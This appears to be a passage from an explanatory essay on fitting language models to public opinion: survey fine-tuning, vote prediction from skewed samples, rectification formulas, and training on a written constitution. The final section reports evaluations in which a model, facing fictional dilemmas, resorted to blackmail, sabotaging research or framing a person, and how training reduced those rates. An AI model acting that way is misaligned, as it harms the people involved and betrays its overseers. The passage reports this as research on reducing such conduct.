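Another option is to train a model directly on polls, whose organisers have already recruited and weighted their respondents. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) presents SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions with about 70,000 sets of answers from groups of Americans. The training set has 3,229 questions from Pew's panel, each with the answers of 22 groups, such as Republicans or people in the South.

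The model receives a question and a group, and gives each option a probability. Training reduces

L = average of Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the share of the group that chose an option, q is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over the options. This loss reaches zero only when the model's probabilities equal the group's percentages. The model therefore learns the whole distribution of opinion, including minority views, and gains nothing from always giving the most common answer.

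The researchers tested four models on OpinionQA and on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. They measured the average Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and people's. For comparison, an equal split across the options had a distance of 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey, while a fresh sample of people had distances of 0.031 and 0.033.

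| Model | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, after training | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Training cut the distance between the models' answers and people's answers by 32 to 40 percent on OpinionQA and by 34 to 42 percent on the other survey. Before training, the smallest model was barely closer to people's answers than an equal split across the options. Even the best trained model remained about three times as far from people's answers as a second human sample would be.

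The improvement extended to groups that were not in the training data. For Llama 2 7B, the distance for people over 65 fell from 0.195 to 0.115, although none of SubPOP's training groups was defined by age. Unlike the original model, the trained model also reproduced how opinions differ by education, with people of similar levels of schooling holding more similar opinions than people of very different levels.

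More data helps, but with diminishing returns, as a quarter of the training questions produced about three quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need about 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07, and there may not be enough good poll questions to supply it.

A pollster could use such a model much as MRP uses a regression, by predicting each group's answers and averaging them, weighted by population share. The benefit for an assistant is less certain, because a model trained on SubPOP learns to predict the answers of a group named in the prompt, and most users name no group.

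### German voters and unrepresentative samples

SubPOP depends on good polls, but a developer may have only a sample of students. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model's background knowledge can make up for a bad sample. The study used a large face-to-face survey of German voters from 2017. The models used traits such as age, income, party attachment and attitude to immigration to predict how a random fifth of the respondents had voted.

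The researchers trained some models on all the remaining respondents and others on only the students, only the residents of Thuringia in eastern Germany, or only the unemployed. They compared fine-tuned Llama models with logistic regression, random forests and CatBoost (which, like random forests, combines many decision trees), three standard statistical methods for tables of data. They also tried correcting the standard methods with importance weights, to make the training group's traits match those of the whole survey.

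The next table shows the standard methods' errors in predicting vote shares, before and after weighting. An error of 30 percent means that 30 percent of the predicted votes would have to move to another party, or to not voting, to match the real result.

| Training group | Share of respondents | Logistic regression | Random forest | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 6% | 29.5%, then 28.2% | 32.2%, then 32.8% | 34.9%, then 40.7% |
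| Thuringia | 5% | 15.6%, then 15.3% | 12.6%, then 12.3% | 13.8%, then 16.0% |
| Unemployed | 2% | 31.5%, then 27.8% | 29.9%, then 30.2% | 32.5%, then 33.3% |

Weighting made little difference, and for CatBoost it raised the error in all three cases. The likely reason is coverage error. Few students are over 60, so even very large weights can't show how pensioners vote.

With the student sample, the fine-tuned models with 3 and 8 billion parameters estimated the true vote shares considerably more accurately than the standard methods did, and also more accurately than GPT-4o, which had no training on the survey. With the Thuringian sample, the 8-billion-parameter model predicted individual votes better than the standard methods, but its vote shares were about as accurate as theirs. It overestimated support for the conservative CDU/CSU and underestimated support for the Greens, as expected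 from its training sample.

The smallest sample, the unemployed, was not enough for training. The fine-tuned models and CatBoost predicted far too many non-voters, and GPT-4o was slightly better than any of them. When trained on every respondent outside the test group, the fine-tuned models and the standard methods were about equally accurate, but the standard methods need much less computing.

A language model seems to help here because its pretraining text contains information about people missing from the survey, such as how older Germans vote. But that text is a self-selected sample too. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o overestimated support for the parties at both extremes and predicted too few non-voters. The method can correct the survey only to the extent that the survey's errors differ from those in the pretraining text.

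Holtdirk and colleagues drew their samples from a well-run survey, so the students hadn't volunteered because of their opinions, as students in a real opt-in poll might have. The language models' training data may also have included the 2017 result, although the large errors before fine-tuning suggest that the models weren't simply repeating it. Even the best models often predicted individual votes poorly, so the researchers call the method promising but not ready for use.

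### Rectification

A researcher who needs an accurate percentage rather than a better model can use *rectification*. This method estimates the model's error on a few people whose real answers are known, then subtracts that error from the model's percentage.

Suppose a model simulates the answers of 10,000 people whose traits match the population's, and 60 percent of the simulated people support a policy. A pollster then asks 100 real people, drawn at random, and 45 support it. The model had predicted that 57 of those 100 would. It overestimated their support by 12 points, so the corrected estimate for the population is 60 − 12 = 48 percent.

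The general formula is

estimate = (1/N) Σ λŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − λŷⱼ).

The first sum is over the N simulated people, and the second is over the n real people. Each ŷ is a simulated answer, each y is a real one, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the estimate relies on the model. When λ is 1, the estimate is the 48 percent above. When λ is 0, it is 45 percent, the result from the real people alone. When λ is 0.5, it is 30 + (45 − 28.5), or 46.5 percent.

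*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three American survey questions. One asked what people had eaten in the past day, and the researchers calculated calories from the answers. The others asked whether people lived better than their parents had at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. For each question, the researchers used 100 real answers to correct the simulated ones, choosing λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

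| How the model produced its answers | Average error before correction | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on earlier answers from the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 86.2% | 3.5% |
| Given each person's demographic traits | 55.6% | 4.3% |
| Given a persona based on each person's earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% |

The errors are percentages of the true average. The 86.2 percent error comes mostly from the food question, where the SubPOP model was off by 181 percent after training only on multiple-choice opinions.

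Most of this large improvement comes from the answers of the 100 real people, whose plain average is already unbiased because the researchers drew them at random. The chosen values of λ averaged only 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 for the three questions, so the simulated answers had little influence. They raised the effective sample size from 100 to between 101 and 114. Relying on the model fully, with λ at 1, made the estimates less precise than using the 100 real answers alone.

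The gain is small because it depends on how well the model predicts individuals. With many simulated people, the largest possible gain in effective sample size is r²/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between simulated and real answers. A correlation of 0.35 gives a gain of 14 percent, and doubling the effective sample size would require a correlation of about 0.71.

Correcting the overall average may not correct the average for each group. On the food question, shifting every answer by the same amount reduced the error for men from 13.9 to 8.7 percent but raised the error for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. The real respondents must also be a random sample of the population, or weighted to resemble one. If the 100 people had volunteered because they felt strongly about the policy, rectification would move the estimate towards their opinions.

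Researchers who can collect more human answers have to decide how to divide them between training and correction. With 1,000 answers to the food question, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error by using 200 to fine-tune the model and 800 to correct its estimate.

Rectification changes the published figure but not the model. In the policy example, the pollster would report 48 percent, but the model would still express support about 60 percent of the time when the next person asked. The method is useful for measuring public opinion with a biased model, but it doesn't reduce the bias in the answers users get.

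### Training on written principles

All the methods so far begin with people's answers, but developers can also write down the values they want and train the model to follow them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for the values and behaviour of its model Claude. It was written mainly by Anthropic staff, with contributions from several Claude models. It has no target population in the statistical sense, so Anthropic can give reasons for its contents but cannot calculate a margin of error for them.

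The main practical question is whether such training affects behavior in situations it didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22 percent of the time.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the misconduct rate only to 15 percent. When the example answers also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much text. But training on cases so close to the test didn't reduce misconduct in separate, broader audits.

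A less similar set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice based on the constitution, generalized better. Training on just 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the best result from direct training, which had taken about 85 million, and the model also did better on a broader test of its conduct. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of misconduct was 19 percent.

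Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AI, also helped, reducing blackmail from 65 percent to 19 percent in one experiment even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues found that these improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for good answers. They concluded that teaching the reasons behind good conduct can work better than giving examples alone, and that doing both works best.

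Such success is not typical. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote for another Anthropic team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer who trains a model to treat both sides of the abortion debate fairly in English therefore can't assume that it will be equally fair in debates about land reform, or in Tamil.

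Written principles can also change what a model learns from other training data. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a set of principles between pretraining and fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which principles their documents had described. If the same holds for ratings, a model's values could depend on a document its raters never saw, even if the developer recruited and weighted those raters perfectly.
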